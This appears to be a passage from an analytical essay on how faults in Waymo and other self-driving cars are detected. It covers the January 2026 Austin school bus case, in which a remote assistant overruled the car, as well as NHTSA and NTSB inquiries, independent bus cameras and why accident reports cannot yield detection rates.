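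The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the January violations. On 12 January, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

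Here the software had chosen the right action and a person overruled it. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the mistake, so it is unclear whether the assistant had a poor view, had too little time or was careless. Asking a person is a good way to resolve doubt only if the person can see more than the robot can. A wrong "Yes" would also have been much less serious than a wrong "No", because it would have delayed an empty taxi by only a minute or so. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car acts on a "No", or have the car wait while its own cameras still detect flashing lights.

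In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA had found most known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

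The inquiry does not establish that the fix failed. Most incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the rest of the school year was more than twice as long. But the fix did not end the violations, and the 12 January case suggests that some of them have causes it was not meant to address. The NTSB's separate investigation began in January 2026, and the agency expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

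### Who or what noticed each fault

| Case | What the car's own system registered | Who or what exposed the fault | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | An object at 5.6 seconds, an emergency at 1.2 seconds | The operator, on looking up | About 1 second before impact |
| San Francisco | A collision, wrongly classed as a side impact | Exponent's engineers, who traced the cause | Within four months |
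| School buses, autumn 2025 | A bus, and a supposed need to get out of its way | Waymo's monitoring, a television report and bus cameras | Up to several weeks later |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A possible school bus with active signals | Bus cameras | After the car had passed |

In all three cases, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian, collision or bus, but the software or a person misinterpreted what they detected. Better sensors alone would probably have changed little, except perhaps in Atlanta, where the car's view of the lights was blocked.

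The bus cameras worked well because they were independent of Waymo's software, so a mistake in that software could not affect them. The school district owned them, and they recorded from the bus whether a vehicle passed while the stop arm was out, which was the rule that mattered. They could not stop the car they filmed, but they could expose a fault that hundreds or thousands of identical cars would otherwise repeat. This kind of detection suits frequent violations that usually do no harm, but it cannot protect the first person a car hits.

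### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

These three cases don't show how often sensors and supervisors miss dangerous faults. The detection rate is the number of faults caught divided by the total number of faults, and accident investigations cover only the missed ones. An operator who misses one hazard in two and an operator who misses one in 10,000 can each be the subject of a single NTSB report.

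In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran out from behind a parked vehicle and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. If she had been a step further back, the car might have stopped in time, and there would then be no public record that it had detected her.

Companies hold some of the missing records. When Uber's operators took over, the car's tablet prompted them to mark whether the situation had been hazardous. Counts of takeovers marked hazardous would show how often people caught a problem, but not how often they took over unnecessarily or missed a hazard.

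The school bus figures have the same gap. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports Waymo's claim that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country and do better than human drivers, who had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals don't show which group has the lower violation rate. For Waymo, 1.5 violations a week would be a rate of 1.5% if its cars met 100 stopped buses a week in Austin, but 0.15% if they met 1,000.

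The counts also depend on who checks for violations. Austin found its violations because it had cameras on its buses and a reason to check them, and a district with neither would report none. In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus and how the company had first learned of each incident. With those answers, one could estimate a violation rate and work out how many of the known violations Waymo had found before anyone else reported them to the company.
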